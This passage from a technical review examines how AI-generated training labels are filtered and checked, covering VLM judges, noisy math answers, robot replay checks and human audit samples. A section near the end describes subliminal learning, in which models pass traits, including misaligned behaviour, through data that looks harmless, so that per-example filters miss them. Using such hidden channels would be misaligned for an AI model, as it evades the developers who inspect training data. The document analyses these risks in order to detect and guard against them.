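| None, only expert actions | 54.8% |
| Written by rules that use the robot's measurements | 80.4% |
| The same comments, shuffled | 55.6% |
| Correct but wordy | 68.0% |
| Written by o4-mini, an OpenAI VLM | 55.2% |

Shuffling the comments removed their benefit but did no further harm. A model trained on shuffled comments can't learn which comment belongs to which action, so the penalty should barely depend on what the policy does. The policy still learns how to move from the expert actions. In *Learning from Hindsight*, however, shuffling ruined the policy because the label specified which task to do.

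The o4-mini experiment directly tested labels written by a VLM, and they helped no more than shuffled ones. Yang and colleagues found that these labels agreed with the rule-based comments on 51.8% of the descriptions of progress, 46.1% of the judgments of the action and only 18.8% of the movement corrections. Errors were only part of the problem. The VLM's comments were also long and varied, and success rose to 61.6% when a larger language model learned from them. With the same larger model and a different type of policy, success reached 71.2%, slightly above the 69.2% with rule-based comments. Results varied by about 12 to 15 percentage points between runs in several of these conditions, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

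### Why near-chance labels can leave the goal intact

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trained simulated robots using VLM labels that were no better than guesses, and the robots still learned. Each robot gets a reward only once it has completed its task, such as opening a drawer. Because it rarely succeeds by chance, a VLM provides hints by choosing which of two images looks closer to the goal. A second model learns from these choices to give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*.

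The robot doesn't receive the potential itself as a reward. For moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its real reward, where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt with $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

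The method sets the potential of the final state to 0, so the hints change the total reward by an amount that depends only on where the robot started. The best policy therefore stays the same even if every score is wrong.

For example, let $\gamma$ be 1 and the starting potential 0.2, and suppose the VLM wrongly rates a closed drawer as nearly open, with a potential of 0.8. Moving into that state gives the robot 0.6, and moving from there to the final state gives −0.8, for a total of −0.2. Going straight to the final state also gives −0.2. If the VLM's score were the reward, the robot could get 0.8 at every step by staying at the closed drawer.

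In these experiments, how training used the labels mattered more than how accurate they were. The VLM chose correctly in 47.7% of comparisons for opening a drawer and 48.5% for opening a door, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. Robots trained with these labels still did slightly better than with the task reward alone. Using the learned score directly as an additional reward interfered with learning on three other tasks, although the VLM's labels for those tasks were 59% to 70% correct.

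Müller and Kudenko also replaced the VLM with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Robots could still learn the door task when every label was wrong. The mathematical guarantee keeps wrong labels from changing the goal but not from slowing learning, and mostly wrong labels tended to slow the robots down at first. Learning became more efficient once at least 60% of the labels were right.

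On four tasks, the VLM preferred the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. The images came in random order, so this bias was equally likely to favour either state and produced scattered errors instead of consistent ones. Random ordering doesn't scatter the errors when a VLM mistakes a bowl for a mug, because that mistake depends on the object and not on the order of the images.

### Wrong answers in mathematics

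When a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, the label is the answer against which a program checks the model's attempts. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 1,209 problems after randomly altering some of the answers. They measured its average score on six tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Original answers | 35.9% |
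| 60% of answers wrong | 34.6% |
| 90% of answers wrong | 31.2% |
| A single problem with a nearly correct answer | 35.0% |
| Reward only for putting the answer in the right format | 28.7% |

With 60% of the answers wrong, the model lost only 1.3 points. With 90% wrong, it did worse than a model trained on a single problem, even though about 120 correct answers remained. Much of the gain over the untrained model came from learning the format, which doesn't require correct answers.

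In this kind of training, a wrong recorded answer affects the model only if the model produces that answer. If the recorded answer is 37 instead of 42 and none of the model's attempts gives 37, the model learns nothing from the problem, just as a robot policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, a wrong pair always affects training, even if the policy would never have chosen the recorded action. Wrong recorded answers are also less likely to reinforce one another. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that wrong answers in this setting form an open set without clear class boundaries, so they may not all favour the same one.

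This protection disappears when the wrong answers are ones the model tends to give. The same researchers replaced the correct answer to their single training problem, 12.7, with wrong ones. On one test, the model scored 73.4% after training with the correct answer, 64.4% with an absurdly large number that it never guessed, and 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer that it could learn to produce.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these, 12,769 problems remained, with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had produced. When trained on these problems, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower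 than when trained on correct answers, and no better than when rewarded for format alone.

When trained on its own mistakes, the model earned more than twice as much reward as when trained on correct answers, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. It also explored fewer alternatives. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. They found no safe error rate, as even 10% wrong answers lowered performance by 1.5 points. Five training algorithms that might have coped better with noise helped little when half of the answers were wrong.

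The model also got worse when every answer was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, scoring 7 to 28 points lower than before training. It had no correct answers to learn from and could earn a reward only by matching a random number by chance.

Errors made by people also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate, whereas making 60% of the mathematics answers randomly wrong lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that plausible errors do more damage than random ones.

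A model that trains on its own filtered labels easily learns the errors that pass its filter, much like the model that trained on its own wrong answers.

### When a model surpasses its labels

A model can also become more accurate than the labels it learned from. In the example with scattered errors, 90% of the labels were right, but a policy that took the most common action was right every time. Researchers study this effect as *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a stronger student model trains on a weaker teacher's labels and outperforms the teacher.

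*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes two mechanisms from earlier theory. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student correctly answers an example that the teacher mislabelled. In *coverage expansion*, the student learns to handle examples on which the teacher had low confidence. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically that a student can learn easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own broader pretraining for harder features that the teacher can't capture. For instance, a robot policy built on a good VLM may already be able to recognize a mug.

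The improvement can be large in theory. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simple two-layer networks in which the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's. In that case, halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions, the student improves less or not at all. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that when data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if it trains too long, perhaps because it eventually learns the teacher's mistakes as well.

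Systematic errors limit this effect. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and recent theory attributes the gap partly to systematic mistakes inherited from the teacher. Whether a student can correct such mistakes depends on how the wrong labels are distributed among similar examples. If only one bowl in a hundred is labeled "mug", the student can learn from the other bowls that the label is wrong, but if most bowls are labeled "mug", it would have to rely on what it knew before.

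The evidence that robot policies can learn well from imperfect VLM labels is encouraging but less direct. In *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, a policy trained on automatic labels performed about as well across 12 kitchen tasks as one trained on human labels. The researchers had discarded clips when the labelling model was unsure and gave several possible instructions. The policy got worse when they kept these clips and repeated each one with every possible instruction. Discarding doubtful labels therefore helped, but this doesn't show the effect of wrong labels that the labelling model was confident about.

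The largest robot study used VLM labels in a way that limits the damage from errors. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, trained 89 policies at the Toyota Research Institute and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. GPT-5 described the robot's movements in detail, using the human-written instruction and hints that a script calculated from the motion. Training on these descriptions made the policies better at following instructions and at tasks they hadn't practised. The descriptions helped most when the policies learned to write them in a first phase and then trained only on robot actions with the original instructions. With this order, a wrong description can distort what the model learns about images and language, but it is never used as the instruction for an action.

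Lin and colleagues also tried having policies write such a description before each action and then act on it, so a mistake in the description could lead directly to a wrong movement. Writing the description first did not improve results in simulation.

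## What filtering cannot catch, and which outside checks can

A filter handles one pair at a time, using the evidence its judge receives, and it can only keep, drop or reweight what the generator produced. It can therefore miss five kinds of problem. The judge may lack the evidence it needs, or it may misread the evidence just as the generator did. Rare and difficult examples may disappear from the data. The remaining pairs may have a flaw as a set that no single pair has. If the same judge tests the trained model, the test misses the errors that the filter missed. Useful checks draw on something other than the judge's output, such as a simulator, a person or a count.

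### Evidence the judge never receives

In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by finding and watching online videos. They discarded every question that a language model could answer from memory or with a text search, so the remaining 3,534 should depend on something visible in a video, such as a number on a scoreboard. A stronger model attempted these questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the attempts. But the judge received only text, with placeholders for the frames the stronger model had viewed. The judge's prompt included a warning that the images were missing and that the reference answer might be wrong.

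Such a judge can recognise an agent that answers without watching anything or keeps repeating the same search. Training on the 2,301 attempts it kept raised a small model's accuracy from 30.0% to 36.7%. But if the agent misreads a 17 on the scoreboard as an 11 and reasons sensibly from there, the judge cannot detect the mistake from the text.

Checking only the final answer leaves a similar gap. In *Learn to Think*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had VLMs solve problems about images and kept the solutions with correct answers. Some of the solutions they kept described things that weren't in the image.

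More often, the judge receives some of the images but not the decisive one. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone et al., 2026) describes robot recordings at the data company Scale that look normal until the last few frames turn green. A VLM that samples frames may never receive the green ones. Always including the final frames made the fault much easier to detect. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on computer-use agents, the judge first lists every requirement in the instruction, then looks for evidence of each one across all the screenshots and actions. This can reveal a failed step that the last screen doesn't show.

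Images lack some of the evidence needed to check labels. Video doesn't record how hard a gripper squeezes, so a filter can't confirm a label such as "with a firm grip" from video alone. Video also shows a robot's motion but not the commands meant to produce it. For synthetic video, an inverse dynamics model only estimates those commands, and the most direct way to check them is to execute them.

### Replaying the actions

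*RoboCurate* does this in a simulator:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a task for a starting image, a video model generates footage of a humanoid robot doing it, and an inverse dynamics model estimates the actions.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the plausibility of the motion from eight frames. Videos with fewer than 3 points out of 5 drop out.
3. A simulated robot performs the estimated actions. This produces a second video, whose motion is certain to match them.
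4. A small classifier compares 16 frames from each video and estimates the probability that both show the same motion. The pair stays if the probability is above 0.5.

If the generated hand moves left towards a bottle and the simulated hand moves right, the estimated actions are wrong, no matter how realistic the footage looks.

The researchers trained the classifier on real recordings without human labels. They paired a recording with a replay of its own actions to make a match, and with a replay from a different moment or from another recording of the same skill to make a mismatch.

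They then compared filters by training a policy on each version of the data and testing it on 24 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts per task:

| Filter | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| A VLM judges whether the video breaks the laws of physics | 22.8% |
| A VLM trained to judge physics does the same | 23.0% |
| Step 2 only | 24.2% |
| Step 2, then a general measure of similarity between the two videos | 26.0% |
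| Step 2, then the trained classifier | 29.3% |

The differences among the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the gain from the full method is not. A hand-labelled sample of 400 synthetic examples helps explain the gain. In 27 of them, the video was accurate but the actions were wrong. The first VLM filter in the table grades the video, so it discarded only one of the 27, while *RoboCurate* discarded 19. For this fault, ψ is therefore 0.96 for the VLM and 0.30 for *RoboCurate*, although with only 27 cases the second figure could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.48.

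The researchers also tested the classifier on 400 matching and 100 mismatched pairs that it hadn't trained on. The precision they report implies that a threshold that keeps 75% of the matching pairs also keeps 42% of the mismatched ones. Filtering helped less when the policy had more demonstrations of the test tasks to learn from. The results in the table come from policies that finished their training on 300 simulated demonstrations per task. With 1,000 per task, filtering raised success only from 34.0% to 34.6%.

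The simulated scene contains the robot but no objects, so the replay can't show whether the hand closes on the bottle or beside it. The comparison also doesn't test whether the instruction matches the video. The pipeline relies on Gemini 3 Pro for that check, and Gemini also writes the original instruction and replaces it if the video doesn't follow it. A video of the robot lifting a bottle, labelled "place bottle in box", could pass every step if Gemini missed the mismatch. *HATS* starts its replay from the instruction and so tests the instruction too, but this requires an agent that can already follow it.

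### Checking after every subtask

*V-CAGE* (Liu, Wang and Ye, 2026) generates long robot tasks in a simulator, such as preparing a desk for work. A language model splits each task into subtasks, and a program carries them out. The program can run without an error message and still fail, for instance because the gripper slips or a switch doesn't flip. Liu and colleagues call these silent failures. After each subtask, Gemini 3 judges from an image of the result whether the subtask succeeded. If it judges that any subtask failed, the attempt ends.

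Adding checks can make a filter reject more good attempts without making it more selective. Suppose each check accepts 90% of successful subtasks and 20% of failed ones, and a task has five subtasks. A flawless attempt then passes with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and an attempt with one failed subtask passes with probability $0.2 \times 0.9^4$, or 13%. The ratio ψ/φ is 0.22, the same as for a single verdict with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.2, but the pipeline rejects about 41% of good attempts instead of 10%. Checking every subtask helps if failed attempts usually contain several failures (with two, the ratio falls to 0.05) or if the narrower question makes each answer more accurate. The second condition is plausible because an image taken right after a subtask shows its result before later actions can hide it.

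Policies trained on *V-CAGE* data succeeded 64.58% of the time across 35 simulated tasks, compared with 46.86% for policies trained on attempts that had merely run without errors. The comparison pipeline also lacked *V-CAGE*'s method for placing objects without collisions, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the VLM.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason to judge computer-use trajectories by subtask. In a long record, the relevant evidence gets diluted, and the judge may average over good and bad parts. Its subtask judge agreed with human spot-checks on 94% of 320 trajectories, leaving about 19 disagreements. These matter more if many were failures that the judge accepted.

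### Many narrow questions instead of one verdict

Choghari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real recordings. Human reviewers had rejected 292 of 4,088 labelled robot demonstrations (7.1%), so a judge that passed every demonstration would have been right 92.9% of the time.

A VLM was first given the full rulebook, some examples and the video, and asked to pass or reject the recording. With whole videos, it caught more of the failures but rejected too many good recordings. With a few frames, it kept more good recordings but missed most of the failures. A second check by the same model made the verdicts more cautious but no more useful.

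The researchers then split the verdict into separate checks for camera faults, unfinished tasks, objects left out of reach and overlapping actions, and gave each check evidence suited to it. This worked best for green, pixelated or discoloured frames, where the VLM caught most of the faults and kept more good recordings than a simple image-analysis script. Blur was harder to detect because it resembles ordinary motion. The checks for unfinished tasks and unrecoverable mistakes were usually right when they flagged a problem, but they missed too many to replace human review.

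For videos from head-mounted cameras, the best detector was a set of decision trees that used simple measurements, such as recording length, pauses and blur. Adding a VLM's answers barely improved it. The researchers calculated what would happen if this detector approved the safest-looking recordings without human review. If it approved half of all recordings, it would let through 4% of those with badly positioned hands and 17% of those in which the person leaned on something for support. If it approved 70%, the second figure would rise to 52%.

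Recordings that make no sense as a task were the hardest to catch. In one, a person sprays a knife instead of sharpening it. The motion and lighting are normal, so only someone who understands the task can detect the problem. The same is true of a competent lift labelled as a placement. Choghari and colleagues advise that a human confirm any rejection made by their checks on robot recordings.

### Measuring the judge with a human-labelled sample

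If the judge shares the generator's mistakes, neither its scores nor its agreement with related models will reveal them. People have to label a sample. The pairs should be a random selection of everything the generator produced, including those the filter would reject, and the reviewers shouldn't know the judge's verdicts. Suppose they check 333 pairs:

| | Correct, according to people | Wrong, according to people |
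|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 210 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 23 | 80 |
| Total | 233 | 100 |

The estimate of φ is 210/233, or 0.90, and the estimate of ψ is 20/100, or 0.20. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat\psi + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\psi(1-\hat\psi)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat\psi$ is the estimate, $n$ is the number of wrong pairs and $z$ is 1.96. With 20 out of 100, ψ lies between about 0.13 and 0.29. The same formula puts φ between 0.86 and 0.93. The residual error rate is 20 out of the 230 accepted pairs, or 8.7%, with a range of 5.7% to 13.0%.

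Having people check accepted pairs is enough to estimate the residual error rate. Estimating ψ requires finding enough wrong pairs, which takes many checks when they are rare. If 7.1% of the pairs are wrong, as in the Scale recordings, finding 100 wrong pairs takes about 1,400 checks.

An average can also hide a shared error. Suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong pairs are lifts labelled as placements, and that the judge accepts 18 of these but only 2 of the other 80. Then ψ is 0.90 for the mislabelled lifts (range 0.70 to 0.97) and about 0.03 for the other wrong pairs. A developer who calculates only the overall ψ of 0.20 would miss that the filter rarely rejects mislabelled lifts.

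Human mistakes distort the estimate most when wrong pairs are rare. Suppose 71 of 1,000 pairs are wrong, and the judge has φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2. If reviewers recognise every wrong pair but also mark 2% of the correct ones as wrong, they mislabel about 19 correct pairs, of which the judge accepts about 17. This raises the estimate of ψ from 0.20 to 0.34. Rechecking the pairs on which the judge and the reviewers disagree would remove most of this error.

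*AgentHorizon* (2026) avoids the reviewing by deliberately pairing instructions with recordings that don't fulfil them. People recorded themselves doing paired computer tasks whose instructions differ in a way that matters, so a recording that fulfils one instruction fails the other. The right verdict is therefore known in advance, even for a trajectory of 195 steps. This tests whether a judge detects a mismatch between instruction and trajectory, but the mismatches aren't those of any particular generator, so a judge could do well on them and still share the mistakes of the model whose labels it has to filter.

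### Using a few human labels to correct many synthetic ones

A human-labelled sample can also correct the training itself. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, worked on image generators that learn from pairs of images, each with a label for the image that people prefer. They kept the human labels for a quarter of the pairs and had a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, label the rest. Let $\hat z_i$ be the VLM's label for pair $i$, $z_i$ the human label, $N$ the number of pairs and $n$ the number with human labels. Training minimises

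$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \mathcal{L}(\hat z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\mathcal{L}(z_i) - \mathcal{L}(\hat z_i)\big]$$

The first term treats the VLM's labels as true. The second uses the human-labelled pairs to measure the VLM's errors and correct for them. If those pairs are chosen at random, the expected total equals the loss with human labels for every pair, however bad the VLM's labels are.

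In effect, the method changes the target for each human-labelled pair to

$$\hat z_i + \frac{N}{n}(z_i - \hat z_i)$$

Pham and colleagues tested the method only on image preferences, but the bottle clips show how it could correct a consistent misreading. The VLM might label 100 almost identical clips of a lift as 1 ("place bottle in box") when the correct label is 0 ("pick up bottle"). If people check 25 of the clips and label them 0, the target for those 25 becomes 1 + 4 × (0 − 1), or −3, while the other 75 keep a target of 1. The average target is then (75 − 75)/100, or 0, which is the correct label. Simply mixing the two kinds of labels would give an average of 0.75, and the model would learn mostly the wrong label.

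The table gives results for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The scores come from PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences:

| Labels used in training | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from the VLM, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

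With the correction, a quarter of the human labels worked about as well as all of them. The differences are small, though, and Pham and colleagues used models instead of people to compare the images.

The correction raised the score for SD 1.5 from 21.46 to 21.90 even with CLIP's labels, which matched human judgments on only about 50% of the pairs, no better than chance. Qwen's labels matched on about 80%.

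The method's gains were much smaller when the image generator labelled the pairs itself, at 0.05 for SD 1.5 and 0.02 for SDXL. A model trained on the human-labelled pairs tends to reproduce those labels, so the correction shrinks towards zero even if the model is wrong about the other pairs. The method therefore needs a labelling model that hasn't trained on the human-labelled pairs.

### Examples that disappear

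Even a filter that makes no mistakes can distort the data. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-VL-7B attempt each of 7,980 mathematics problems with images several times. They kept every attempt that reached the known correct answer and discarded the rest. The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the filtered examples came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest.

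If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem that it solves 90% of the time contributes 7.2 correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time contributes 0.4. About two thirds of the problems with a 5% success rate contribute nothing. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, more than 40% of the questions in one geometry dataset had no correct solution after ten attempts.

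The imbalance grew over repeated rounds. By the fifth round, the model's solutions to the hardest problems were 56.5% shorter than at the start, and shorter than its solutions to easy ones. Repeating the rare correct solutions so that every problem solved at least once appeared equally often raised the average score on three tests from 41.0 to 42.8. Repetition can't bring back problems the model never solved, so Zhong and colleagues reuse failed attempts. They keep the part before the first doubtful word and have the model continue from there.

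In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) measured coverage before and after a filter that included VLMs. They generated portraits of 28,000 artificial people, evenly distributed by age, race and gender. Then they removed images with unusual colours or textures, images that a majority of several VLMs judged faulty or mislabelled, and faces that were too similar to others. About 15,000 people remained.

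| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality (FID, lower is better) | 65.6 | 57.7 |
| Share of the variety in real faces covered | 0.596 | 0.580 |
| Age imbalance | 0.0001 | 0.121 |
| Race imbalance | 0.00004 | 0.007 |
| Gender imbalance | 0.000001 | 0.004 |

The last three rows give the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even distribution, which is 0 if all groups are equally common. The images improved, but the ages became less balanced. The resulting dataset is still far more even than four widely used datasets of people, whose divergences average between 0.45 and 0.58 across the three attributes. It is unclear how much the VLMs contributed, because the similarity filter targeted groups that were rare in the generator's training data.

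*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports the same tendency in filtering with CLIP, which matches images to text. Filtering a large web dataset this way removed data relating to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates, and groups that were already rare often lost the most.

Developers sometimes remove rare cases on purpose. In *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), an automatic judge passed 2,959 of 5,293 phone-app trajectories, and the researchers then dropped two of those because their apps appeared at most eight times.

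Filtering doesn't always narrow the data. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) tested for this in model-generated tasks and found that the filter removed poor tasks while preserving the variety of the valid ones. The study also shows why variety matters. With 200 training tasks, collecting more attempts per task slightly hurt performance on new tasks, and it helped steadily only with 800. *SPARQ* (2025) found that selecting synthetic reasoning problems for quality helped with problems like those in training, while selecting for diversity helped with unfamiliar ones.

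Developers can detect such losses by counting objects, actions and scenes before and after filtering. They can then collect more of whatever has become rare, or correct the labels of rejected clips instead of deleting them, as with MMPF. The counts shouldn't rely on the generator's labels, because if the generator calls bowls mugs, the data will appear to contain plenty of mugs. Comparing the data before and after filtering also can't reveal anything that the generator never produced.

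### Flaws that only the whole set has

Suppose a two-armed robot lifts bottles with its left arm in half of the clips and its right arm in the other half. The motions are equally gentle, but the generator adds "carefully" only to the labels for left-arm clips. Every label is true, so a judge that checks them one by one has no reason to reject any. Yet a policy trained on them may learn that "carefully" means "with the left arm". Counting which words go with which actions would reveal this pattern, but other patterns are harder to find.

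Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*. The journal version of their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broadly misaligned behaviour. Checking the sequences one at a time doesn't catch this, because nothing is wrong with any of them.

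In these experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same base model. A Qwen agent that trains on GPT-4o's labels, as in OS-Genesis, wouldn't meet this condition, but a model that trains on its own filtered labels would. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive sentiment towards subjects such as New York City or Ronald Reagan passed between different model families through normal-looking text.

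Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and notes that the student inherits the trait only some of the time. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues tested mainly simple traits and don't know the mechanism. This work shows that inspecting single examples can't rule out such effects, but none of it used robot labels, so it doesn't show that labelling pipelines suffer from them.

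Testing the trained model against a control can reveal a transmitted trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a design that would also suit labelling pipelines. Two teachers start from the same VLM. One learns to prefer a certain visual trait, and the other trains on the same images with balanced labels. Both then produce numbers for the same pictures of plain geometric shapes, and a separate student trains on each teacher's numbers. If the first teacher's student chooses the trait more often than the other student, the preference came through the numbers. The equivalent for robot labels would be to train two policies on the same clips, each with labels from a different generator. This kind of test finds only the traits that someone thinks to look for.

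A set can also drift over repeated rounds of synthetic training. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then completed biographies from their opening words, trained on the results and repeated this for five rounds. The researchers measured how differently it recognised the professions of men and women, where a higher gap means a larger difference:

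| Round | Gender gap | Perplexity | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | 16.07 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 13.60 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 12.07 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 10.55 | 32.1% |

Lower perplexity normally indicates a better language model, so a developer who monitored only perplexity would have seen steady progress while the gap grew by almost half. But Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so it may have fallen simply because synthetic text is more predictable.

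They conclude that bias grows before other abilities decline. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed. By the fifth round, general knowledge had also declined a lot. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from examples, the gap rose to 18.82 by the second round and then fell to 13.45, while general knowledge dropped to the level of guessing.

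The study used one small text model and one dataset, and it didn't test filtering. A judge that assessed each biography separately would probably not have stopped the drift, because a biography of a female nurse or a male professor is realistic. Measuring the gap after every round detects the drift, provided the test uses human-written biographies, as it did here.

### When the judge that filtered the data also grades the result

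Every pair that survives a filter has already passed the filter's judge, so running the same judge again is a poor measure of the pairs' accuracy. Testing the trained model with that judge has the same weakness and can even reverse the result of a comparison between models.

In the earlier example, 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs are wrong, and 2,000 of those are misreadings that the judge shares. Suppose developers train three policies, one on all the pairs, one on those the original judge accepts, and one on those an unrelated judge accepts. The unrelated judge accepts 90% of correct pairs and 10% of wrong ones. Assume also that all three policies reproduce errors in their training data at the same rate, and that the original judge treats each policy's behaviour as it treated the labels.

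| Data selected by | True success | Success according to the original judge |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| The original judge | 76.8% | 89.0% |
| An unrelated judge | 95.5% | 88.8% |

The original judge rates the second policy slightly above the third, although the second fails about five times as often. The judge's rating can't rise much above 89%, because the judge rejects a tenth of correct behaviour and accepts most of the wrong behaviour that remains.

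Even an ensemble such as Pomms would accept errors that all its members share. An outside check needs a source of truth that was not used to produce or select the data. This can be a simulator that tracks where the objects are, people who score the attempts without knowing which policy made them, or a test like CF-Object, which uses instructions for unusual actions in familiar scenes.

These tests also make errors. The hand-written rules in *AgentRewardBench*, for example, rejected many successful web trajectories. Trials on real robots avoid that problem, but they are slow, so sample sizes are small. *RoboCurate* used its replay check to choose the best of four generated videos for each example, then trained a humanoid robot on the results. Success at pouring from a can, a task the robot had never practised with real data, rose from 12.5% to 25.0%. Each policy had 24 trials, with half a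 point for partial success, so the score rose from 3 points to 6.
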